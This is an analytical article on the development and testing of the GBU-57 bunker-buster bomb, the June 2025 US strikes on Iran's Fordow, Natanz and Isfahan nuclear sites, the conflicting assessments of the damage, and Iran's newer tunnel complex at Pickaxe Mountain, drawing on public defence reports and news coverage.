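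The study was especially important because the MOP could not penetrate all the rock above the halls, but the ventilation shafts offered a way past nearly all of it. Planners could locate the shafts most easily while Iran was still building the site, and Caine showed reporters a picture of three shaft openings that he dated to June 2008.

DTRA also relied heavily on simulation. Caine said that early in the MOP's development, so many specialists were modelling its effects that they were secretly the biggest users of supercomputer time in the United States. He also spoke of "hundreds of test shots". Most of these must have used scaled-down models or rocket sleds, because published records include only a few dozen full-scale drops.

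### How far Fordow shaped the design

In engineering, a "design case" is the target or load that sets what a product must be able to do. Fordow was not the design case for the MOP's weight or basic shape, which DTRA had settled by 2007. TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes* notes, in discussing Caine's account, that DTRA had worked on the bomb for years before 2009, but that it entered service only after Fordow had become a central concern.

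The programme sped up in 2009. On 8 July, eleven weeks before the public learned of Fordow, the Pentagon's comptroller asked Congress to move about $68 million so that B-2s could carry the first four bombs by July 2010. Central Command, which covers Iran, and Pacific Command, which covers North Korea, both backed the request, which ABC News published in *Is the U.S. Preparing to Bomb Iran?* (2009). Either Fordow or North Korea's tunnels could explain the hurry. Caine did not say which month the DTRA officer saw the file.

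Fordow's influence on the bomb became clearer soon after Boeing delivered the first ones in 2011. In January 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon planners had judged the bomb incapable of destroying Iran's most fortified underground sites, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Seeks Mightier 'Bunker Buster' Bomb vs. Iran* (2012). The Pentagon asked for about $82 million to improve it. Fox News' *Pentagon calls for urgent upgrade of massive bunker busting bombs* reported that congressional appropriators agreed a month after Iran announced that it would begin enriching uranium at Fordow. Pentagon press secretary George Little denied that the weapon was meant as a signal to any one country.

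In April 2012 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reached the seemingly more favourable conclusion that the MOP could effectively attack "selected" hard and deeply buried targets. The two judgements are compatible if Fordow was not among those selected, but the list of targets is secret.

### Modifications and tests

The Air Force then redesigned a critical part, which DOT&E did not identify, and tested the new design on a rocket sled, a rail vehicle that drives a weapon into a target at high speed. Between 2013 and 2017, it made a further series of changes called Enhanced Threat Reduction, later Enhanced Threat Response. Their details are classified, except that they included protection against jamming of the GPS signals that guide the bomb. The table lists the full-scale drops from B-2s that DOT&E has reported since 2012.

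| Date | Bombs | Purpose and result |
|---|---|---|
| June to October 2012 | 5 | Redesigned part; all five successful |
| May to July 2013 | 2 | Guidance under GPS jamming; successful after two aborted flights |
| October 2014 to April 2015 | 3 | Second phase of modifications; successful |
| December 2016 to May 2017 | 5 | Fourth phase of modifications; one partial failure |
| December 2020 | 1 | First smart fuze design, against a simple tunnel |
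| August 2021, November 2021, May 2022 | 3 | Performance of the bomb during the smart fuze programme |
| Fiscal 2024 | 2 | Fix for a fault between bomb and B-2; smart fuze in the second test |

The 21 bombs in the table slightly outnumber the Air Force's first order of 20.

The May 2017 test most resembled the later B-2 strike on Fordow because three aircraft each dropped a bomb on the same target. DOT&E traced the partial failure that January to circumstances that arose when crews used the wrong tactics, and asked the Air Force to find the root cause. It also asked DTRA to keep improving the computer models planners use to match the bomb to a target.

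The smart fuze had a different purpose from the earlier changes. In July 2018 the Pentagon approved an urgent request for a MOP that could attack valuable buried sites about which it had "limited threat intelligence". Fordow hardly fit that description, since DTRA had been studying it for nine years by then. A fuze that can sense a room would be more useful against a site whose construction nobody had watched.

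The Air Force started the fuze programme in August 2018 and dropped a bomb fitted with the first design on a tunnel in December 2020. The Pentagon showed video of that test at Caine's briefing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'15 Years of Incredible Work'*. The Air Force had planned to put the fuze into service in fiscal 2022, but each realistic test needs a purpose-built tunnel, and DTRA's construction ran late and over budget. DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Modification* for fiscal 2021 reported that the Air Force had withdrawn money from the full-scale tests as a result. Shortages during the pandemic and the loss of priority at the test range added to the delay.

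DOT&E recorded no significant testing of the fuze in fiscal 2023. The fuze was first tested in a full-scale target in fiscal 2024, in the second of that year's two full-scale tests. But the Air Force had cut the number of smaller-scale tests by about half and had not fully funded the last large tests. DOT&E then expected testing to finish in fiscal 2028, ten years after the Pentagon had called the need urgent.

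Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* describes the June 2025 strikes as validating the recent modifications and concluding testing. DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme the following month. But its next annual report, covered in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze* in March 2026, still urged the Air Force to complete adequate tests before "eventual fielding" of the smart fuze. The bombs that hit Fordow therefore probably had the older type of fuze, with a preset delay.

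### Why only the B-2 could deliver it

DTRA originally meant the MOP for both the B-52 and the B-2. The B-52 dropped the bomb in the early tests, but the Air Force never approved it to carry the MOP in combat. A MOP has no engine, so the aircraft must fly fairly close to the target before releasing it, and a B-52 is easy to see on radar. The comptroller's 2009 request specified "high threat environments", meaning places with strong air defences. The B-2 is the only American bomber in service that is stealthy and has the lifting capacity and bomb bay to carry a MOP. No American ally has a comparable aircraft, so Israel could not have carried out the attack even with borrowed bombs.

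Both the target and the choice of the B-2 constrained the bomb's design. In February 2011, the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) described the work under way as changing the B-52 demonstration design so that the bomb would fit the B-2. But Major General C. R. Davis, who ran Air Force weapons development at Eglin Air Force Base, told the defence writer Robbin Laird in 2010 that designers should start from the future target and not from the dimensions of an existing aircraft. Laird (2025), in *From Development to Deployment*, offers the MOP as an example of this approach.

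Each B-2 carries two MOPs. The Air Force built only 21 B-2s and had 19 left in 2025, so the fleet could deliver at most 38 bombs in one raid, and fewer in practice because some aircraft are always in maintenance. The June 2025 raid used seven B-2s to drop 14 bombs. The crews flew for 36 hours without landing (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*), so a second raid would not have followed quickly. The first order of 20 bombs was enough to load ten aircraft, about half the fleet. More bombs would have allowed a larger raid, but any beyond 38 could only have been used in later raids.

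The programme relied on one type of aircraft, so small faults could also stop its tests. In May 2013 a poorly soldered wire in the MOP's release equipment forced a B-2 crew to abandon a test, and the next month DOT&E recorded another aborted drop, caused by a recessed connector pin. Later modifications to the B-2 contributed to the missed tests of fiscal 2021 and 2022.

### Which steps were reactions

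The MOP and Fordow were developed over the same period, and Laird calls the years from 2008 to 2010 "a real-time arms race" between American penetrators and Iranian engineering. The timing test requires each side to have acted after it could have known about the other's step. Iran's first construction at Fordow, from 2002 to 2004, came too early to be a response to the MOP. Construction resumed in 2006, after the MOP project had started, so it could in principle have been a response, but Iran's letter to the IAEA cites threats of attack without naming a particular weapon. The threat from ordinary guided bombs was reason enough to build inside a mountain, and so was the wish to hide the plant.

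Laird suggests that Iran had learned from Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in September 2007. The dates fit for the Iraqi strike, but Iran had resumed work on Fordow more than a year before the Syrian one.

Iraqi bunkers, perhaps along with Natanz, prompted the MOP project, not Fordow. The Air Force had wanted such a bomb before the war in Iraq. More broadly, the project was a response to other governments burying valuable things beyond the reach of existing bombs.

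The evidence that the United States was reacting to Fordow is much better after 2009. DTRA studied Fordow while Iran was building it, the Pentagon improved the bomb after finding that it fell short against Iran's deepest sites, and planners designed an attack around Fordow's shafts. Caine cited Fordow as the reason for this work, but he was speaking publicly, days after the raid, when people were disputing how well it had gone. The 2011 budget documents mention only general types of target, such as command posts and weapons stores, as one would expect whether the Air Force was concealing a particular target or wanted a bomb for many. The July 2009 acceleration is weaker evidence than the 2012 upgrade, because the Pentagon had already sought money to put the MOP on the B-2 in 2007.

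There is no public sign that Iran changed Fordow's depth after the bomb became known in 2007. It had already dug much of the complex by then. Its most visible countermeasure came in the days before the American raid in June 2025, when workers covered the ventilation shafts with concrete. TWZ points out that the caps would also have kept out soldiers, so Iran may have been preparing for a ground raid as well as for the MOP.

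## The June 2025 strikes on Fordow and Natanz

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft wrecked the power supply at Natanz and the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant there. But Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June with Operation Midnight Hammer, an attack on Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. At Isfahan, Iran turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges use and kept enriched uranium in tunnels.

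Wasserbly (2025) reported for the defence publisher Janes that seven B-2s flew east from the United States while a decoy group flew west over the Pacific. In all, 125 aircraft took part, according to TWZ's *B-2 Strikes On Iran*. The bombers dropped twelve MOPs on Fordow at about 2:15 a.m. Iranian time and two more, one aircraft's load, on Natanz. An American submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan.

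### Through the ventilation shafts at Fordow

General Caine explained the Fordow attack at a Pentagon briefing on 26 June (transcript in Iran Watch, 2025). He said planners chose two ventilation shafts as the way in and assigned six bombs to each. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days before the attack, but the planners knew the size of the caps, which Caine would not disclose.

At each shaft, the first bomb removed the cap. The next four were meant to enter the open shaft, descend at more than 305 metres per second and explode inside the complex. The sixth was a spare, in case an earlier aircraft or bomb failed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that all five later bombs went down the shaft, so the spare was apparently used too. Caine said that most of the damage came from blast and overpressure (a sudden, violent rise in air pressure) moving through the open tunnels.

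The MOP could not have reached the halls by digging through the mountain. Even if each of the six bombs at one shaft had dug the full 5 metres possible in medium-strength rock, the hole would have been 30 metres deep, about a third of the way to the halls. A bomb falling down an open shaft would cover the whole distance in about 0.3 seconds.

The attack is therefore better evidence of how well American planners knew Fordow than of the MOP's ability to pierce a mountain. The planners had watched Iran build the site and knew where the shafts were and which openings led most directly to the halls. People without that knowledge could easily misread the result. A day before the briefing, NPR suggested from satellite images that the bombs had fallen in pairs, with the first cracking the rock so that the second could go deeper. It also noted that the bombers seemed to have aimed at the ventilation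 system.

The bomb's size still mattered, because the first one had to break the concrete and each later one carried more than two tonnes of explosive. But the method needs a fairly straight shaft that is wide enough for the bomb, and the attacker has to know where it is. Simple countermeasures can also weaken it. Iran's hurried concrete caps did not stop the attack, but breaking them took two of the twelve bombs.

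Caine said that crews had built, loaded and released the bombs correctly, and that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded. Intelligence and the pilots of the following aircraft had confirmed the explosions. His description of the damage underground, however, came from modelling, and the video he showed was of a test. "We don't grade our own homework," he said, explaining that the military leaves damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

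### Why Natanz and Isfahan were different

At Natanz, the MOPs did penetrate the cover over the main enrichment halls, which are shallow. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, overlays an image of the bombs' entry hole on an older one taken during the halls' construction, and shows that the hole was directly above a hall that contained centrifuges. The IAEA also found signs of direct hits on the underground halls. Natanz is therefore better evidence than Fordow of the MOP's ability to penetrate, though only against a shallow target whose layout was visible in old satellite images.

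The tunnels at Isfahan run under a mountain and have three entrances. The submarine's missiles hit the entrances and buildings on the surface. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group led by David Albright, reported that the attack destroyed all three entrances, along with ventilation equipment that served the tunnels.

The Pentagon has not publicly explained why it dropped no MOPs on Isfahan. CNN reported in late June 2025 that Caine had told senators in a closed briefing that the tunnels were too deep for the bomb to be effective. Its sources had heard his remarks or been told of them. Fordow's halls were also too deep for the bomb, so depth alone does not explain the choice. Planners probably had no suitable shaft to target at Isfahan, as they did at Fordow. At least some of Isfahan's ventilation equipment was at the tunnel entrances, and a cruise missile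 can enter a hillside tunnel more easily than a falling bomb can.

The contents of the tunnels were different too. An enrichment plant stops if it loses air or power, but uranium in sealed containers needs neither. Blocking the entrances could keep Iran from reaching the uranium for a while without destroying it. Albright and colleagues say the Tomahawks may have had a newer warhead that can penetrate hard targets, in which case the damage inside could be severe. The Pentagon did not answer their questions about it.

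### The competing assessments

President Trump announced on the night of the attack that the three sites had been "completely and totally obliterated", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. used 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran* (2025). Caine was more cautious the next morning, saying that initial assessments indicated "extremely severe damage" at all three (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

A leaked report from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, then contradicted the president. An American official told NPR that the DIA had found that the strikes did only limited damage to the advanced centrifuges at Fordow and delayed the programme by "a few months" at most. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2025) describes the report as a "low confidence" assessment that the strikes had probably not destroyed key components. The White House called the leak an attempt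 to demean Trump. On 25 June Trump softened his position, telling reporters that the intelligence was "very inconclusive" and that the damage could have been very severe.

Hegseth attacked the report at the briefing. He said the DIA had written it a day and a half after the strike, without consulting the other agencies, to help commanders decide whether to hit the targets again. He added that the DIA had stated in the report that a proper assessment would take weeks and that severe damage was likely. That is compatible with the leaked finding, because some machines can survive at a severely damaged site.

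He then read out a statement that CIA director John Ratcliffe had issued the night before. Ratcliffe cited "a body of credible intelligence", including new information from a source that had been reliable in the past, and concluded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. The CIA did not publish the intelligence. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave a lower estimate of the delay, one to two years.

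Israel's Atomic Energy Commission judged that the American strike had made Fordow "inoperable". Washington Free Beacon's *Hegseth* also quotes the commission as saying that the attack had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by "many years". The chief of staff of Israel's armed forces spoke of a setback of years as well.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is more guarded, because the agency had only commercial satellite images and other open sources. Its inspectors have not entered Fordow since 10 June 2025, three days before the war began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had still not let the agency into any of the bombed facilities, and that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

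| Assessor | Date | Evidence | Confidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June 2025 (US time) | None given | No doubt expressed | All three sites "obliterated" |
| General Caine | 22 June 2025 | Initial damage assessment | Provisional | Extremely severe damage at all three sites |
| DIA | About 23 June 2025 | Unpublished early intelligence | Low | Limited damage to Fordow's centrifuges; a few months' delay |
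| CIA | 25 June 2025 | Unpublished intelligence, including new information from a source with a reliable record | "Credible"; no level given | Several key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | By 26 June 2025 | Unpublished | Not stated | Fordow inoperable; weapons effort set back many years |
| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July 2025 | Unpublished internal assessments | Not stated | One to two years' delay |
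| IAEA | 3 September 2025 | Commercial satellite images | Damage "expected" at Fordow; "indications" of direct hits at Natanz | Very significant damage at Fordow; extensive damage at Natanz |
| Albright and colleagues | November 2025 | Commercial satellite images and IAEA reports | "Likely" for both plants; unknown inside Isfahan's tunnels | Enrichment programme significantly set back |

The American and Israeli governments both had an interest in declaring success, and neither published its evidence. The DIA is unlikely to have deliberately understated the damage, since a low estimate went against the interests of the administration it served, but it wrote its report before much evidence had come in. The IAEA and Albright's group showed what they relied on, but satellite images could not show the damage inside underground halls.

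### The halls and the centrifuges

At Natanz, the evidence of damage to the halls is fairly strong because the hole, the position of the hall and the wrecked power supply are all visible from above. Iran filled and capped the hole. By November 2025 it had repaired none of the electrical equipment and had scattered at least 19 cooling units around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack. Albright and colleagues take the dispersal as a sign that the plant was not running, since a working plant would need the cooling.

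There is much less evidence about Fordow. In late July 2025, Iran built roads to the two bomb entry holes and put up a crane beside one, apparently to inspect the damage. It then filled both holes. Soil still blocked the tunnel entrances in November, and Albright's group thought it likely that nobody had used them. Iran's own engineers may therefore have had only a partial view of the halls. They would have to rebuild the ventilation before the plant could run again.

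More recent images are inconclusive. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) mentions activity at both Fordow and Natanz in early 2026, but the agency could not tell what it was for. New American and Israeli attacks in 2026 damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz. In July, images obtained by CNN showed no sign of restoration at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

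A centrifuge spins so fast that a shock or a sudden loss of power can ruin it even if the hall around it stays standing. Before the war, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at Fordow and the two Natanz plants. Iran International reported that Albright's group estimated the strikes had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000, which the group took to be all of the installed machines.

That estimate is inferred from the damage to the sites, since nobody has published a count of broken centrifuges. Iranian officials indirectly supported it by saying that Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. They may have said this to discourage another attack, but it is consistent with the images from Natanz. Even if most of Fordow's advanced centrifuges survived the blast, as the DIA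 judged, Iran has shown no sign of using them there.

Iran also had centrifuges that it had built but not installed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* counts these among the surviving parts of a programme that it otherwise calls "effectively destroyed". Their number is unknown because Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the IAEA could no longer track production.

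### The enriched uranium

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the stockpile, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, and that the agency and Western governments believed most of it was intact.

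Iran may have moved some of the uranium before the bombs fell. On the first day of the war, its foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that the country would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". At the briefing on 26 June, a reporter asked about satellite photographs of more than a dozen trucks at Fordow two days before the attack. Hegseth replied that he knew of no intelligence that anything had been moved. The photographs alone are weak evidence that uranium was moved, because the trucks could have been bringing soil to block the entrances.

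In November 2025 the IAEA still thought the uranium had not left Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, though Iran could have moved it around within those sites. Diplomats have said that much of the most highly enriched material was in Isfahan's tunnels. Iran probably regained some access to the tunnels' northern entrance within days of the June strike, and in early 2026 the IAEA regularly saw vehicles at the tunnel entrance. If the uranium was inside, the Tomahawks delayed Iran's access to it only briefly.

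Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium stockpile is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) named other places where some of the material might be buried, including Fordow itself and two tunnel sites near Natanz. Murphy reported that the uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026.

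Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the war began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Albright's group thought that Iran had probably not installed centrifuges there before the war.

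### How long a delay

Estimates of the delay range from a few months to many years, partly because they refer to different tasks. The CIA estimated how long Iran would need to rebuild destroyed facilities, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission assessed the delay to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons, which also depends on scientists and weapons laboratories that Israel had attacked. Public accounts of the DIA's report do not make clear what Iran would have been able to do again after a few months.

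Rebuilding the old programme would take Iran far longer than making material for a first bomb. Iran would need thousands of centrifuges, a new plant to make uranium gas, and imported equipment that sanctions make hard to buy to replace Natanz and Fordow. It would need only a small fraction of those centrifuges to raise its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade, because most of the enrichment work is already done. It could do that at a small hidden site if it still had the uranium and enough working centrifuges, but it would then have to make the weapon itself.

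On the first measure, "a few months" now looks too low. Albright and colleagues found minimal progress five months after the war, and the images from July 2026, more than a year after the strikes, showed no repairs at the three main sites. But the long stoppage is an unreliable measure of the damage done in June 2025, because Iran may have chosen not to rebuild sites that its enemies could watch and bomb again, and the renewed war in 2026 brought further damage.

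Nobody has the evidence to give a reliable figure for the second measure, the delay to Iran's nuclear program. In August 2026, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) still warned that Iran might have enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs. The delay could be years if that uranium is under rubble or the spare centrifuges are gone, and much shorter if Iran has kept both.

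## Deeper tunnels in Iran and American attempts to reach them

Iran has spent six years building a tunnel complex inside Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, a mountain two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant. English-speaking analysts call it Pickaxe Mountain. No bombs fell on it in June 2025. With Fordow and Natanz out of action, it became the site that worried American and Israeli officials most.

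The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much longer war. A memorandum in June stopped the fighting for a few weeks, but it resumed on 7 July (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). The American campaign paused in late July, and further strikes around the Strait of Hormuz followed, according to a chronology from the Council on Foreign Relations.

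### Six years of digging

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and suspicion fell on Israel. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, announced that Iran would build a replacement "in the heart of the mountain" nearby. Excavation began late that year.

Four tunnels lead into the mountain. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* describes their entrances as U-shaped. The bend prevents a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens a blast wave before it reaches the rooms. Iran has also built a wall around the foot of the mountain, most of it before June 2025, and later began a fence inside the wall.

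Analysts disagreed at first about whether the June 2025 strikes had changed the pace of work. CSIS reported that excavation sped up that summer. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, found no acceleration or expansion by September 2025. They thought Iran was finishing tunnels it had already dug, including a main eastern entrance left until last, possibly because water kept flowing out of it. CSIS's longer record partly supports them, showing heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024 and then a quieter period until January 2026.

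The clear surge in activity came after that. CSIS compared six years of satellite radar images, in which undisturbed desert looks dark while concrete, metal and graded roads look bright. From January 2026, every road in the complex grew brighter at once, while the area of freshly exposed soil shrank. The most likely cause is heavy traffic and new paving, with little new digging. Sharper photographs from July and August 2026 confirmed that Iran had paved the roads with concrete, raised and thickened the entrances, and flattened or removed much of the excavated rock. CSIS concluded that the work had probably moved inside the mountain.

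Nobody outside Iran has shown what the tunnels contain. CSIS lists three possibilities: the centrifuge assembly plant that Salehi announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for weapons-related tasks such as shaping uranium metal. Israeli intelligence told American officials that Iran had moved centrifuges into the tunnels in the autumn of 2025. In July 2026, Israel National News' *Israeli assessment* (2026) reported an Israeli assessment that the complex already held the components for an enrichment plant and that the United States could not destroy it. Asked about the centrifuges that month, Trump replied, "They may have, we don't have it on record."

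The satellite images do not settle the question. CSIS saw only construction vehicles and no increase in internal security, which suggests that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium. Iran could still be storing centrifuges there, since storage needs no ventilation plant or cooling. Israel National News' *US Assessment* (2026) cites a September CNN report that American officials expected Iran to shelter its nuclear programme in the mountain. Iran's foreign ministry called reports of activity there baseless (Ammon News, *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless*, 2026). Photographs of fresh concrete seem to contradict this denial, unless the spokesman meant only nuclear activity.

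### Estimating the depth

Outside analysts cannot see the rooms, so they use elevation data to estimate the thickness of the rock above them. They subtract the height of the tunnel entrance from the height of the ground above the place where they think the rooms are. This assumes that the tunnel is level.

The summit is about 1,608 metres above sea level. If a level tunnel started at about 1,463 metres and ran to a hall directly under the summit, the hall would have about 145 metres of rock above it, which is near the top of the range of published estimates. A hall to one side would have less. On a hillside that slopes at 20 degrees, moving the hall 100 metres sideways removes 36 metres of cover, and moving it 180 metres reduces the cover from 145 metres to about 80. The tunnel's slope matters less. Builders often drive tunnels slightly uphill so that water drains out, which reduces the cover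 by a few metres, while a 5 per cent downward slope over 300 metres would add 15 metres.

In 2023, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California gave the Associated Press the most quoted depth estimate, 80 to 100 metres, citing the piles of excavated rock and other satellite data. CSIS objects that the piles show only how much rock came out, not where it came from, because a tunnel of a given length produces the same amount whether it runs level, up or down.

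Scientific American gives a much larger figure for Pickaxe Mountain, 5,275 feet (1,608 metres), which appears to be the summit's height above sea level. It cannot be the depth of rock above the tunnels, because they would then be more than twice as deep as the deepest known bunkers.

Both 80 and 145 metres are far beyond the MOP's reach, so the uncertainty about depth hardly matters for conventional bombs. It would matter in a nuclear attack, because a large nuclear weapon exploding on the surface could destroy tunnels at some depths in that range but not at others.

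### Sabotage, then bombing

Iran decided to build at Pickaxe Mountain almost five years before any air force dropped a MOP in combat. Iran knew about the bomb, which the Pentagon had publicised since 2007, so it could still have been a motive. But Iran gave the loss of the workshop as its reason, and it announced the decision about two months after the explosion.

Sabotage better explains why Iran moved the workshop than why it chose a mountain. Guards and searches can stop a smuggled explosive without 80 metres of rock, and a tunnel does not stop every saboteur. In April 2021, for example, an explosion cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz. Iran probably had air attack in mind as well, but that doesn't show that the MOP prompted the choice. Iran may have wanted protection from Israel's much smaller penetrators, which a few tens of metres of rock would defeat. A tunnel that enters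 near the foot of a mountain gains depth at little extra cost as it goes in, so the builders need not have aimed for any particular depth.

Construction since June 2025 is easier to connect with the bombing. The best example is an older tunnel complex in a neighbouring mountain, which Iran built in 2007, left dormant for more than a decade and began using again around 2020. An image from August 2025 shows workers reinforcing its entrances with thick concrete slabs and covering the slabs with soil. Albright and colleagues note that Iran laid similar slabs over Fordow's ventilation shafts shortly before the American attack. The timing is consistent with a response to the bombing, and ordinary construction does not explain why Iran reinforced the entrances 18 years after building the tunnels. However, Iran had already been tightening security at those entrances for two years.

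It is less clear whether the strikes prompted the 2026 surge in construction at Pickaxe Mountain. The surge began seven months after them, and a site would get roads and finished entrances anyway once the digging was done. The entrances may have been made thicker because cruise missiles had destroyed all three entrances at Isfahan.

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered nuclear and missile industries to move so deep under a mountain that "even B-2 planes could not reach them", according to JNS, an Israeli-focused news agency. If Khamenei gave that order, it would be direct evidence that Iran was responding to the American bomber and its bomb. But Netanyahu was justifying a war that had opened with Khamenei's killing, and Israel has not published the intelligence behind the claim.

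### Isfahan, Parchin and the missile bases

Iran protected its tunnels at Isfahan by blocking the entrances with soil. Albright's group reported in February 2026, before the new war began, that all the entrances were covered. The soil made it harder for a missile's blast to reach inside and for soldiers to get in. It also kept Iran from quickly reaching any uranium inside, which is tolerable for a storage site but not for a working enrichment plant.

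Iran responded more directly at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Israel bombed a building there called Taleghan 2 in October 2024, and by early 2026 Iran had rebuilt it inside a concrete shell and covered the shell with soil. The old building had no shell, so this is one of the clearer examples of one side reacting to the other. However, the shell added metres of cover, whereas a mountain would have added tens of metres, and the site remained an obvious target. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) named it, along with Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible target of a limited American attack.

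Iran also keeps ballistic missiles and their launch vehicles in tunnels. These bases are easier to disrupt than a uranium store because each launcher has to come out through an entrance. Israel bombed tunnel entrances at several of them in June 2025. According to PBS, Trump claimed during the 2026 war that 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone by late March, then lowered the figure for missiles to 82 per cent in mid-May. Iran kept up attacks after both claims, but these attacks don't show how well the tunnels held up, because neither figure separates weapons destroyed in the open from weapons trapped underground.

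### Threats without a strike

No public report of an attack on Pickaxe Mountain had appeared by early December 2026. In July, Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) described the site as untouched in both wars. On 4 November, Cook (2026) wrote in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that the United States had not struck it in June 2025 or in the campaign that began in February. Live coverage on 14 November by Reals and Osborne (2026), *Netanyahu says it's time to remove Iran threat "once and for all"*, mentions no strike either. However, Albright and colleagues could not rule out rumours of "a different kind of attack", presumably sabotage, in June 2025.

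Trump had been threatening to attack Iran's Pickaxe Mountain since July. He said on 21 July that American forces would hit the area "probably pretty soon", warned Iran in September not to "get cute" there, and told an interviewer on 15 October that "we may have to go there", according to The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026). In early November he suggested the operation could take as little as an hour.

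The simplest reason for leaving the site alone in 2025 may be that it was unfinished. According to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), the later obstacles were the need for proof of nuclear activity, a depleted stock of bombs, and planning that had to be accurate to within metres. Trump's remarks suggest another reason. He said in July that centrifuges in the mountain meant nothing without uranium, and that "we follow the material". On that view, the threat to strike the mountain is useful even if he never carries it out, because it gives Iran a reason to keep its uranium elsewhere.

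Albright and colleagues describe two options for Iran. It can gather its surviving uranium and machines in the mountain, but it would expose them to attack while digging them out and driving them there. Or it can build new capabilities slowly, checking everything it imports or buys from civilian firms for poor quality and sabotage.

### Attacks on the entrances

CSIS thinks the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan. This functional defeat could stop construction and trap whatever is inside. Submarines and ships could launch the missiles, so the attack would not use any MOPs.

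The result would be temporary, as it was at Isfahan, and Pickaxe Mountain has four entrances to keep closed. American forces would have to watch the site and strike again whenever crews made progress. CSIS calls repeated bombing of Iran's nuclear sites unsustainable. Iran could respond by thickening the entrances further, digging new ones, or equipping the tunnels so that people inside could work for weeks without new supplies.

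### Planning, test tunnels and new bombs

Reports in September 2026 described American planning for an attack on Pickaxe Mountain. The Jerusalem Post wrote of continuing discussions in the United States about how to target it if Trump decided that negotiations had failed. As at Fordow, the planners have satellite images of the site going back to the first excavation. But they have had six years to study it instead of fifteen, and Albright's institute says that no schematics of the interior are available, though it had them for other Iranian sites. It is not publicly known whether the site has several levels, and CSIS does not know whether bombs could get in through a weakness in the ventilation, as they did at Fordow.

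Iran has also seen how the Fordow attack worked. It could bend, narrow or spread out its ventilation shafts, or protect them with heavy covers, well before a war instead of a few days before. If Iran altered parts of the site that the planners had studied, their work could quickly lose value.

Planners test their ideas on replica tunnels at White Sands in New Mexico. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a contract, announced on 27 February 2026, for work there ahead of a classified live-fire test. Trevithick considers the work a possible sign of an attack on Pickaxe Mountain. The sign is ambiguous because the Air Force still had smart-fuze tests to finish and was developing a new penetrator, and either programme would need such a tunnel. A test could show how a bomb and fuze behave in a known layout, or how far blast travels past a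 bend, but not whether the layout matches the one in Iran.

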